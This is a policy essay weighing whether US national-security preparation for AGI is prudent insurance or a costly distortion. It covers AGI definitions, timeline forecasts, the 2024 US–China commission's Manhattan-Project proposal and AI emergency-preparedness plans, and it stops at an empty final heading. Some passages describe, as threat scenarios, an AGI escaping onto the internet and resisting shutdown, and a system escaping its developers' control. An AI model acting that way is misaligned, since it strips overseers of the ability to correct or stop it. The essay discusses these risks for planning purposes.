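# Preparing for AGI in National-Security Policy: Cheap Insurance or Costly Distortion?

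## What does it mean to prepare for AGI, and why do security analysts disagree about it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. It is uncertain whether or when anyone will build it, and researchers disagree on how they would recognise it. AGI has nonetheless become a subject of US defence and foreign policy. Over the past three years, a commission that advises Congress has called for a state programme to build AGI, Congress has ordered the Pentagon to study it, and the policy research institute RAND has set up an initiative on how AGI would affect world politics.

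Some analysts regard preparing for AGI as ordinary prudence, arguing that it costs little and that a government caught unprepared could lose a great deal. Others think that planning around AGI already does harm, whether or not AGI ever comes. The two camps disagree partly about the technology, but at least as much about what preparing involves, since people use "preparedness" both for a committee that writes a report and for a state effort to build AGI before China does.

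### What AGI means

Writers define AGI in many ways, and the differences matter to a government. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, an essay that introduces RAND's initiative, use the term for human-level or superhuman cognition across a wide variety of tasks, so it covers both a machine as able as a competent professional and one far beyond any person. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), needed a definition that a panel could score. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, and that costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. The forecasting firm FutureSearch sets a stricter price condition, requiring that AI be able to do most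 purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people.

Company leaders also define AGI differently. In *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, Salvaggio (2025) contrasts Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who describes AGI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, with Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, who describes it as any system that can turn $100,000 into $1,000,000. Salvaggio also finds half a dozen shifting descriptions of AGI in a single conversation between the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI.

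Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability in general. The line between it and AGI is blurry, as Mitre and Predd's definition shows. Since September 2026, the US executive branch has used "Super Intelligence" as its name for what statute calls artificial intelligence, most of which is neither AGI nor superintelligence.

A vague goal is a bigger problem for a policy than for a research field, because officials need to know when a plan applies and when it has achieved its purpose. Congress has already legislated on AGI without defining it. The text of section 1535 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), uses "artificial general intelligence" four times but defines only "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem". The section requires senior Pentagon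 officials to assess any pursuit of AGI by adversaries. A profitable trading program might qualify as AGI under Suleyman's test but would fall far short of Amodei's.

The price conditions in the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI could also exclude systems that matter for security. An intelligence agency might run a system that cost fifty times as much as the analysts it replaced if the system could do in an hour what took them a month. That system would not be AGI under the institute's definition, so a government that waited for AGI in this sense before acting could be late. Vague definitions are also useful to companies, which, as Salvaggio points out, can present nearly any product as a step closer to a goal that nobody has specified.

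### Four kinds of preparation

The cheapest way for a government to prepare is to forecast how AI will develop, work out what AGI would mean for the armed forces, and run exercises. In Section 1535, for example, Congress ordered the Secretary of Defense to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of senior officers and officials, which must meet at least every three months. The Deputy Secretary must report the committee's findings to Congress by 31 January 2027, and the section expires at the end of that year.

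A government can also protect AI models and the data centres they run on from theft and sabotage. A rival who copies a model's trained parameters (its weights) gets the model without paying to train it. According to the national-security law site Lawfare, Congress used section 6601 of the same act to have the National Security Agency's AI Security Center write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states.

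Resilience measures strengthen society's defenses rather than changing the AI models themselves. For example, if advanced AI lowers the skill needed for a biological attack, governments can require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, so that an attacker with excellent instructions still cannot buy the material. Screening would also help against attackers who have no AI.

Finally, a government can try to build AGI before a rival does. In 2024, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a crash programme to do this, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

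Much of the dispute comes from calling all four "preparedness". The Steering Committee takes up some hours of senior officials' time and expires by law. A crash programme would stake very large public sums on the assumption that AGI is within reach, and Beijing would have good reason to treat it as a bid for military advantage. When a proponent defends the committee and a critic attacks the crash programme, they can seem further apart than they are. The shared label may also lead an official who set up a committee because of the insurance argument to feel that consistency demands the crash programme, even though that argument depends on low cost and the programme would be expensive.

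### The hedge view and the distortion view

Supporters of hedging argue that uncertainty about AGI is itself the reason to prepare. By a hedge they mean a measure that costs little if AGI does not come soon and limits the loss if it does. Mitre and Predd grant that timelines, technical paths and consequences are all unsettled. They ask policymakers only to accept that AI that substitutes for or exceeds human capabilities is technically credible, since a government that assumes otherwise risks being "intellectually bankrupt the moment AGI arrives, whenever and however it arrives, if it arrives". Supporters see this as ordinary planning, since defence ministries plan for many wars that they do not expect to fight. In *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, the advocacy group ARI welcomed the Steering Committee on the same grounds, as planning today for the risks of tomorrow.

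Analysts who see AGI preparation as a distortion argue that it builds policy around something nobody can specify, and that it mainly benefits the firms that raise money on the promise of AGI. Salvaggio regards AGI as a thought exercise that draws officials away from better-defined, achievable goals. One of the traps he describes is "generality debt," in which decision-makers postpone hard engineering and social choices in the hope that a general machine will settle them later. People can hold this view and still think AGI is possible. Their concern is that governments already have AI systems, some of them in weapons and intelligence work, that fail in ways officials could be fixing. On this view, talk of approaching AGI changes what officials pay attention to and what they are willing to do, even before any AGI exists.

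Analysts therefore disagree less about whether AGI will come than about whether preparing for it does harm beyond the money spent. Critics describe three such harms. The first is crowding out, in which one problem takes attention, staff or money from another; the neglected problem here would be the military AI already in use. The second is securitization, a term from international relations for the process by which people come to treat an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. Critics fear that secrecy and emergency powers will displace ordinary regulation. The third is racing. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and provoke a response. If Chinese leaders interpret American preparation as an attempt to reach AGI first, they may speed up their own work, and the United States will have helped create the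 danger it was preparing for.

A proponent who counts dollars and a critic who counts these drawbacks can disagree about whether the same measure is cheap. But all three charges are claims about what happens when governments prepare, so evidence can count for or against them.

### Earlier sceptics

Scepticism about AGI has a history inside the defence establishment. In January 2017 JASON, an independent group of scientists who advise the US government, delivered the Pentagon-sponsored study *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence*. The scientists described AGI as a small research area whose fame among futurists, science fiction writers and the public was out of proportion to its size or success. They advised the Pentagon to keep its AGI portfolio "modest" and to put significant money into AI that augments human abilities, which they thought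 much more promising.

The Federation of American Scientists (2017), summarizing the study, relayed the view that a robot revolt against humans was far off and might never happen. The scientists also objected to the word "autonomy". They argued that a weapon that follows complicated rules on complicated sensor data is automatic, and is "not even a small step" towards a machine that sets its own goals. Their practical worry was reliability, because engineers had no established way to verify and validate deep neural networks. They saw this as a potential obstacle to military use, especially in lethal systems. The crowding-out charge rests on the same concern that existing systems still need work.

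Official opinion was already divided. Three months earlier, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had recommended investing in research on longer-term AI capabilities and how to manage them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, singled out this recommendation for praise in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

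JASON advised the Pentagon to spend little on AGI because it judged that AGI was not then advancing rapidly. It also recommended maintaining a group of knowledgeable people to track whichever parts of AI were moving fastest. If AGI began to advance rapidly, the case for spending little would weaken, but the case for tracking AI would be at least as strong.

Sceptics also cite a more recent survey, in which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence polled 475 researchers for a study of the field's future. Salvaggio, writing in March 2025, reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI, and that 77% would rather prioritise systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit than pursue AGI directly. He takes the first figure as good reason to doubt that AGI is near, but a researcher may expect scaling alone to fail and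 some further idea to succeed. The second figure concerns what researchers should try to build, not what a defence ministry should plan for. The poll is also old for this field. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scores forecasts against the eighteen months to October 2026. He concludes that AI experts underestimated progress, that superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) underestimated it more, and that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic.

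### How far the forecasts diverge

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The panel's dates for AGI assume that this happens. Multiplying the two answers gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050, but these figures are approximate because multiplying the medians of separate answers doesn't necessarily give the median combined forecast. The superforecasters' median year was 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts.

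The AI Futures Project, a small research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress. It forecasts when AI will reach a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid 2030. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) brought the dates forward again in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

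| Forecaster | Milestone | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert on the panel, April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | 10% by January 2027, 90% by April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2029 | 10% by January 2027, 90% by January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland, August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2030 | 10% by June 2027, 90% by October 2070 |

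These rows measure different things. An Automated Coder would be a step on the way to AGI, and the August forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. But three colleagues who feed their own estimates into a shared model still get very different ranges. Kokotajlo's covers a little over three years, while Lifland's covers forty-three. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in its larger panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty.

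Forecast dates for AGI also move in both directions. By the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project had pushed its forecasts back, to 2034 for superintelligence, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, published a study of Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had been growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail METR could give, and METR's team did not fully agree, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

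Days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, absent a deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. The blogger Zvi was less confident. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that others were overreacting.

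The slower forecasts have underestimated progress in at least one respect. In the spring, the median expert on the panel expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would complete, four times out of five, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. Completing software tasks is far short of performing every non-physical occupation, and the panel might still be right about 2050. But its errors so far, like those Todd counted, have been in expecting progress to be too slow, and it answered before METR's November findings. Forecasters who expect AGI early have changed their predictions too often for anyone to base a budget on their latest year.

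A government doesn't need to settle this before it buys a hedge. A hedge's value depends on its cost, the loss it would avert and the chance that it will matter, so a cheap enough measure against a large enough loss is worth having even at quite low odds. The panel's rough 20% by 2039 would be high enough, and a much smaller probability might be too. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* rejects Anthropic's early date but still gives it about a 6% chance, which is higher than the probability of many contingencies in defence planning.

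Governments also need years to train staff who understand the technology and to secure data centres, and they cannot count on experts to tell them when to start. Lifland's median forecast for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 in under three months, which is less than the longest gap section 1535 permits between Steering Committee meetings. Zvi concludes that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when 2027 passes without event.

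The timing of AGI matters more for larger preparations. A crash programme makes sense only if AGI is likely to arrive before the money runs out, so its advocates need something like the early forecasts to be right. The later AGI comes, the longer officials must give attention to preparations before getting any use from them, so a date like 2050 helps the critics even if it does not refute the case for a hedge.

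## What did the US–China commission propose in 2024, and how was it received?

In November 2024, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) called for a crash programme to develop AGI. Congress created the Commission in October 2000, and party leaders in the House and Senate appoint its twelve members. According to USCC's *2024 Annual Report to Congress* (2024), its mandate is to report each year on how trade and economic ties with China affect national security, and to recommend laws or executive action where appropriate. It cannot fund programmes or issue rules, and Congress can ignore its recommendations. Some early coverage confused the Commission with Congress. For example, The Decoder headlined its article *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, although the text correctly described a commission's recommendation.

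The Commission's advice carries some political weight because its members come from both parties and voted unanimously for the 2024 and 2025 reports. In the letter that opens USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), the chairman and vice chair listed the ten most important of the 32 recommendations, with the AGI programme first. But the commissioners voted on a whole report of nearly 800 pages, so the vote does not show how many of them strongly supported the AGI programme. At the launch, Cleveland (2024), in *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*, summarised the technology recommendations as dealing with export controls, technology imports, outbound investment and coordination with partners, without mentioning AGI.

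### What the Commission asked for

The Commission asked Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It also asked Congress to give the executive branch broad multiyear contracting authority, with funding, for agreements with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to direct the Secretary of Defense to give items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the Pentagon's highest priority for industrial orders. The full recommendation takes up less than half a page of the report's technology chapter, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), and specifies no budget, lead agency or deadline.

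The request for multiyear contracts addresses a real problem, because Congress normally appropriates money one year at a time and a company deciding whether to build a data centre wants a firmer commitment. A multiyear contract commits the government to buy for several years, usually with compensation if it cancels. Stopping would therefore be expensive, which would make the contracts attractive to companies but might lead a later government to regret them.

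The DX rating comes from the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a set of regulations under the Defense Production Act of 1950. Most military orders carry a lower rating, DO. A company in the United States that receives a rated order must generally accept it, fill it before unrated commercial orders where the two conflict, and pass the rating on to its own suppliers. DX orders also take priority over DO orders. Only the Secretary of Defense or the deputy secretary can give a programme DX status, and few programmes receive it. Defense Secretary Robert Gates gave it to mine-resistant vehicles in 2007, when roadside bombs were killing troops in Iraq and factories were not delivering the vehicles as fast as the Pentagon wanted.

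A rating moves one customer ahead of others in the queue, without providing money or extra factories. This suits a single type of vehicle with a known list of parts, but an "ecosystem" has no clear boundary. In the chapter, USCC staff describe AI as depending on chips, software, cloud services, data and large amounts of electricity. If orders for all of these carried the top rating, they could delay other defence programmes that need the same components, and the rating would give officials little help in choosing among the AI orders.

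It would also have limited power over the supply of advanced chips, the scarcest item. The staff note that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes almost all of the advanced chips that Nvidia and AMD design. American priority regulations do not bind its plants in Taiwan, so the Pentagon could make Nvidia fill one buyer's orders first but could not require those plants to make more chips.

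The recommendation also leaves open how centralised the programme would be. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, with leading researchers working together under tight security. A single project would pool chips and staff and give officials fewer sites to guard. It would also put a very powerful technology under one chain of command, and outsiders could no longer check one company's claims against another's results. The Commission wanted funding for leading companies "and others", which suggests several contractors. Using several contractors would be less secure than a single project, but it would not require rival firms to merge.

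### The evidence for a Chinese race

On the day of the release, Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely replied the same day that the evidence for this was thin. He had found only a few references to AGI in the report, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Lovely objected that the Commission had published nothing to show that China was racing, though he did not claim to know that it wasn't.

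His complaint holds for the technology chapter, where one would expect to find the evidence. AGI appears in the recommendation on the third page but nowhere in the roughly 25 pages of analysis of AI. USCC staff describe a Chinese government that wants to lead the world in AI and spends heavily on it. They cite the State Council's 2017 plan to make China a leader in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030, an estimate of more than $150 billion in state-led semiconductor investment since 2014, and a national data-centre project into which the government had put about $6.2 billion. A government might make the same investments to modernise its factories or its armed forces.

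Much of the analysis describes a China that is behind in AI and pursuing several aims at once. The staff cite an estimate that Chinese firms trail the leaders by about five years in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Alibaba's chairman said in April 2024 that Chinese companies were at least two years behind American ones in AI. About 50 Chinese companies were developing models, and Baidu's chief executive complained that there were too many and that they wasted computing power. Regulators required developers to submit between 5,000 and 10,000 questions that a model would refuse to answer, roughly half of them about political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A state that had made AGI its overriding goal would more likely have concentrated its scarce chips at a few companies.

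The military evidence also concerns narrower uses. Margarita Konaev and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined almost 2,000 contracts that the Chinese military awarded between April and November 2020. They found 119 that dealt directly with AI. Autonomous vehicles accounted for 38% of these, and intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance for 17%. The Commission's staff warn that the data covers only unclassified purchases from before ChatGPT, so it cannot rule out a later change of direction.

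To say that China is racing towards AGI is a claim about its intentions, and the chapter contains no evidence that China has that intention. A defender of the Commission could still fairly argue for watching Chinese AI closely, because chips, data centres and large language models are inputs to AGI whatever Beijing calls its policy, and a Chinese company might build AGI without any state plan.

The USCC hearing *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024) had no panel on AGI. One panel covered the risks of Chinese information technology in the United States, another covered military AI and quantum technology, and a third covered commercial applications. Testimony from CSET discussed investment in Chinese AI, the institutions behind it and how Beijing governs it.

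Helberg, who co-chaired the hearing, came close to the idea of AGI in his opening statement when he called AI "a factory for intelligence" that could solve any puzzle. His economic argument was that China has four times as many people as the United States, so if it merely matched American productivity, it could have four times the GDP and perhaps four times the military. He concluded that "parity means the West is losing". This argument supports keeping a broad lead in technology whether or not Beijing is interested in AGI, but it assumes that China could raise productivity across its whole economy to the American level.

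The Commission may have known more than it published. It received classified briefings and told Congress in a letter that it places some findings in a classified annex where appropriate. The letter's examples of briefing topics include Hong Kong, Taiwan and China's overhead surveillance, but not AI. If classified evidence for Helberg's public claim exists, some members of Congress may be able to weigh it, but the public cannot.

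Lovely also accused the commission of not understanding AI. Most of his examples are accurate when checked against the report's technology chapter, though he made a small mistake himself.

| Lovely's claim | What the technology chapter contains |
|---|---|
| The whole report has 344 endnotes | 626 endnotes in this chapter alone |
| The authors refer several times to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed | One such reference, in a passage on late 2022 |
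| They mistake OpenAI, a company, for a model | Yes: they call it "a closed model" |
| They confuse ChatGPT with the models that run it | Yes: they list "ChatGPT and GPT-4" as if these were two models |
| They garble what generative AI does | Yes: they write that models "transmit algorithms into text" |
| Their definition of AGI is inconsistent | Yes: AGI need only match humans, but must also surpass the best of them at every task |

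Errors such as misnaming a chatbot suggest that nobody with technical knowledge read the draft closely, which is a worry when the advice is to mobilise an industry. The commission could still be right that AGI would matter enormously. Lovely's mistake about the endnotes helps his case, because the staff sourced the chapter heavily, down to the share of faulty chips in Huawei's production, but cited nothing for a race to AGI.

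### Reactions to the proposal

In support of the programme, Helberg told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit periods of rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. He was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that sells to the US military. That is a possible conflict of interest, though it does not make his argument wrong.

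Evidence in the Commission's own chapter weakens the argument. USCC staff attribute China's dominance in batteries to years of subsidy, control of minerals and manufacturing scale. They also cite research finding that China struggles to spread AI innovations through its universities and industry. Both examples suggest that a country can gain more by adopting a technology widely than by having it first. AGI might be an exception if the first such system could rapidly design better ones and keep its owner permanently ahead. The case for a crash programme depends on something like this being true, but the Commission did not argue for it in the chapter.

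People who work on AI safety objected that a race would leave too little time to make AGI controllable. They also pointed out that the recommendation contains nothing on safety, testing or alignment (making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend). The Commission's staff discuss US–China talks on AI safety, including a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, but mainly to show that Beijing's commitment is shallow.

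Some critics also feared that the proposal would provoke Beijing, a concern that the papers *Superintelligence Strategy* and *The Manhattan Trap* later discussed. The chapter gives a small precedent for such a reaction. In May 2017, Google's AlphaGo defeated China's top player of the board game Go, a loss that Chinese commentators called a "Sputnik moment". China's State Council issued its national AI plan two months later. Lovely cited as a precedent the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a nonexistent Soviet lead in long-range missiles.

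Other analysts doubt that AGI can serve as a target at all. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn have criticised the pursuit of AGI for drawing attention from military AI already in use. Salvaggio's complaint about shifting definitions also applies here, because the Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" and added that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Officials who relied on the first phrase could say they had reached the goal with a system that matched an ordinary professional, while those who relied on the second might spend for decades. A contractor would presumably favour whichever reading helped it get paid or have its contract renewed.

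China's state-run newspaper China Daily (2024) cited experts who said the document made Washington seem weak and on the defensive. The article mentioned the AI programme alongside a proposal to revoke China's normal trade status. This looks like routine rebuttal, and it gives little idea of what Chinese planners concluded.

### How far the Manhattan Project comparison holds

The Manhattan Project was the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. When the US Army took charge in 1942, physicists had known about nuclear fission for more than three years and had rough estimates of how much material a bomb would need. The engineering was uncertain, but everyone involved knew what would count as success, and the test in New Mexico in July 1945 showed that the bomb worked. No comparable test exists for AGI. USCC staff quote the view that assessing AI models "is an art, not a science",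 a remark about comparing chatbots already on the market.

Secrecy would be harder too. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime project, could house scientists in closed towns and restrict what they told each other. Even so, spies passed the design to the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949. AI research is already much more open. According to the chapter, Chinese companies build on openly released American models and rent access to restricted Nvidia chips through cloud providers. American researchers had published more than 130,000 AI papers with foreign collaborators. A programme could work in secret from now on, but it would lose some of that exchange, and others would keep what they had already learned.

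The US government also specified the bomb, paid for it and was its only buyer. AI companies sell mainly to businesses and consumers, and the Commission's staff judge that national-security uses probably need only a fraction of the infrastructure that the commercial market needs. The Pentagon would be a minor buyer asking to be served first. It could commission specific defence systems, but it would have much less influence over what the companies built for everyone else.

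The biggest difference from the Manhattan Project is ownership. The government owned the wartime plants and what they produced. DuPont, the chemical company that built the plutonium works at Hanford, took a fee of one dollar and gave up its patent rights. Today private companies own the leading American models and employ the people who make them. The Commission proposed to pay these companies but did not specify who would own the AGI. If the companies kept it, taxpayers would have helped to finance a private monopoly. If the state took it, the companies would lose the core of their business, and the government would have to buy it or force them to hand it over.

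Private money was also scarcer at the time of the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion, or somewhat over $30 billion at today's prices. No private firm would have paid for it. By the chapter's figures, American multinationals in high-tech industries spent $529 billion on research and development in 2021, so a public programme now might replace some private spending instead of adding to it.

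The proposal also fits poorly with the same chapter's account of China, in which staff blame state direction for waste in Chinese innovation. They quote CSET researchers who found that most of Beijing's public–private investment funds fall short of their ambitions, partly because of unrealistic goals and a lack of market discipline. The Commission does not explain how an American programme would avoid the same faults.

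Another part of the history bears on Helberg's claim. American leaders backed the bomb largely because they feared Germany would get one first. In late 1944, Allied investigators following the armies into Europe found that German scientists were nowhere near a weapon. The project continued because it was already well under way and the United States was still at war with Japan. A crash programme started to beat a rival can easily continue after officials learn that the rival was not racing.

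### What came of it

Congress did not adopt the idea in the next two defence authorization acts. The act for fiscal year 2025, passed a month after the report, created no AGI project. The following year's act provided only for the Steering Committee, which has no authority to build AGI.

By November 2025, Helberg was no longer a commissioner and the Commission was looking closely at other technologies. None of the six hearings it held for USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) was on AI, and commissioners travelled to southern California to learn about quantum technology. The report's introduction lists AI with quantum computing among "over-the-horizon technologies" that could speed up China's military and intelligence capabilities. That is milder than talk of a race, although a general introduction would not necessarily discuss AGI.

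The closest official parallel came that same month, when President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The order requires the Energy Department to link its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform. Researchers are to use it to train AI models for science, and to have AI agents test hypotheses and automate parts of their work. The fields covered include nuclear fusion, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors. The department had 270 days to try to show the platform working on at least one problem.

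Although both have been compared to the Manhattan Project, the Genesis Mission differs from the Commission's proposal. The order directs it at scientific problems rather than AGI. It relies on existing authority and whatever money Congress appropriates, so it creates neither the contracting power nor the DX rating that the Commission wanted. Officials can also judge it by ordinary results, such as whether a laboratory found a useful material sooner than it otherwise would have. If AGI never arrives, the laboratories should still have better data and computing, so the Mission could be worth its cost, unlike a programme whose only stated product is AGI.

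### Whether the proposal counts as a hedge

The proposal fails as a hedge, first because of its cost. The Commission named no price, but a programme on the scale it described would be expensive, and the multiyear contracts would keep spending high even after officials had begun to doubt the programme. The proposal also would not clearly limit the damage AGI might do, because it is meant to bring AGI sooner and the Commission included no plan for keeping AGI under control.

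Supporters could still call the programme insurance against China getting AGI first. Its value depends on how likely China is to do so without an American programme, and on how much public money would speed up companies that are already trying. The Commission's staff found the United States ahead in advanced chips, computing power and AI models, which suggests that the risk was modest in 2024, though Chinese progress since then could have raised it. Even if AGI were near, the programme would be worthwhile only if getting it first were decisive and the United States needed government money to do so. That makes it a bet on a particular future, though someone confident of all this has good reason to support it.

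Parts of the proposal could serve as hedges. Congress could authorise the executive branch to reserve computing capacity in an emergency, with a spending cap and an expiry date. The Pentagon could work out in advance which AI components would merit a DX rating and which other orders that rating would delay. The government could easily abandon either step, and neither would require it to announce a race.

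## Why do proponents call preparation cheap insurance?

Most analysts who want governments to prepare for AGI propose something much smaller than a Manhattan Project. They want plans, exercises and officials who understand the technology, and their case is much like the case for fire insurance. They argue that an AGI crisis could do enormous damage and that the chance of one is too high to ignore. They also argue that officials would not have time to work out a response once a crisis began, and that planning ahead costs very little compared with what it might save. CNAS (2025), a Washington defence think tank, accepts that nobody knows how to define AGI, whether it is possible or whether people could control it, but maintains that policymakers should still take precautions against the worst outcomes.

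"Insurance" is a loose term for preparation. Insurance compensates for a loss after it happens, and no payout could make up for the disasters these analysts describe. Preparation is more like a sprinkler system, which limits the damage if it suits the kind of fire that breaks out. The argument therefore depends on how much of the loss preparation would prevent, and on whether preparing could itself cause a disaster.

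### What a government could lose

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) gave a Senate subcommittee RAND's list of what could go wrong. He began with "wonder weapons". AGI might suddenly give one state a decisive capability, such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim could not retaliate in kind. It might also shift the balance of power more slowly, as armed forces adopt it at scale. Hiding could become harder, for example, or large numbers of cheap weapons could beat a few precise ones.

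An AGI could also act as a "malicious mentor" that talks non-experts through making a dangerous weapon. It might act on its own, escaping onto the internet and resisting attempts to turn it off. Finally, the pursuit of AGI could cause instability before anyone builds one, because a state that believes its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage might strike first or build up its arms.

These dangers call for different preparations. A government that fears wonder weapons will want to get AGI first, or at least to know quickly if someone else does. One that fears a slower shift will care more about how fast its forces can adopt new technology. Mitre, citing Michael Horowitz, notes that adopting a technology has mattered more than inventing it in the history of military innovation. Horowitz is also one of the critics of Washington's interest in AGI.

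Some of these problems could arise without AGI. A model skilled only at hacking could be a wonder weapon in cyberspace, and one skilled only in virology could be a malicious mentor. This helps the case for preparing, since defences against such models would be useful even if AGI never came. Instability complicates that case because it comes from states' efforts to reach AGI and their beliefs about each other's efforts, so American preparations could add to it.

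Mitre called the emergence of AGI plausible and asked what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million top programmers. That is a good reason to write a plan, but it doesn't show how large the loss would be. Mitre did not estimate any costs or probabilities.

### Why proponents do not want to wait

Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, judge it plausible that AGI will emerge between 2030 and 2040 or even earlier, though with substantial uncertainty. The main conclusion of the workshop in *AI National Security Scenarios* was that governments must prepare for a full range of AI futures, including AGI within five years. But the insurance argument depends on the probability of a very damaging crisis, which differs from the probability of AGI because AGI might arrive without a disaster and a weaker system might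 cause one. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel implied roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. If one in ten such arrivals led to a disaster, a figure chosen only for illustration, the probability of a disaster from AGI arriving by then would be 2%.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) compares planning for AI with counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, in which officials prepare for threats without knowing exactly what form they will take or when they will come. Wasil and colleagues propose an AI equivalent of the White House pandemic preparedness office, which Congress created to detect biological threats, ensure that response plans exist and coordinate the agencies that would carry them out. They argue that a plausible threat to national security deserves a plan even while experts disagree about how likely it is.

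Proponents work through three scenarios. In the first, a company uses an AI system to speed up its own AI research until its staff can no longer follow the experiments, and the system escapes their control. In the second, a foreign state steals the weights of a powerful model. In the third, a company publishes the weights of a model with safeguards against helping to make biological weapons, and within a few months someone finds a cheap way around the safeguards.

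Wasil and colleagues find weak points at every stage of the government's response. Employees of the AI company would probably notice the danger first but might not know whom to call. A junior official who heard about it might report it to a superior who did not see why faster AI research was a security matter. The agencies might then have only days or weeks to act, without having settled which of them was in charge. If a company is about to lose control of its system, Wasil and colleagues want the government to halt development, secure the weights and assemble experts within 48 hours. Officials who had never discussed such an order would have to establish in that time whether they could legally give it. Once weights are stolen or published, the government can do even less, because nobody can recall them. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* also concludes that governments must develop the tools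 and plans for a crisis long before it arrives.

The comparison with pandemics and terrorism shows that governments can plan for a crisis without knowing when it will happen. It does not help estimate the odds of an AGI crisis, because epidemiologists and police can count past pandemics and attacks, but there are no past AGI crises to count. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) also draws on history, citing the September 11 attacks, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Each upset an American president's plans, although policymakers could have foreseen many of the forces behind it. These cases show that governments neglect foreseeable shocks, but they include only shocks that happened, and a fair count would also include foreseeable ones that did not.

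Planning is also cheap only up to a point. Of the measures Wasil and colleagues recommend, a hotline with trained staff or a regular interview with AI researchers would cost little, as does the Pentagon's Steering Committee. Placing inspectors inside companies would cost more, and building military-grade data centres much more. They also suggest that officials begin to outline a national or international AI project in case an emergency requires one. The outline would be inexpensive, but a president in a hurry may well adopt whatever plan already exists, and the project itself would be expensive.

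### What participants lacked in RAND's exercises

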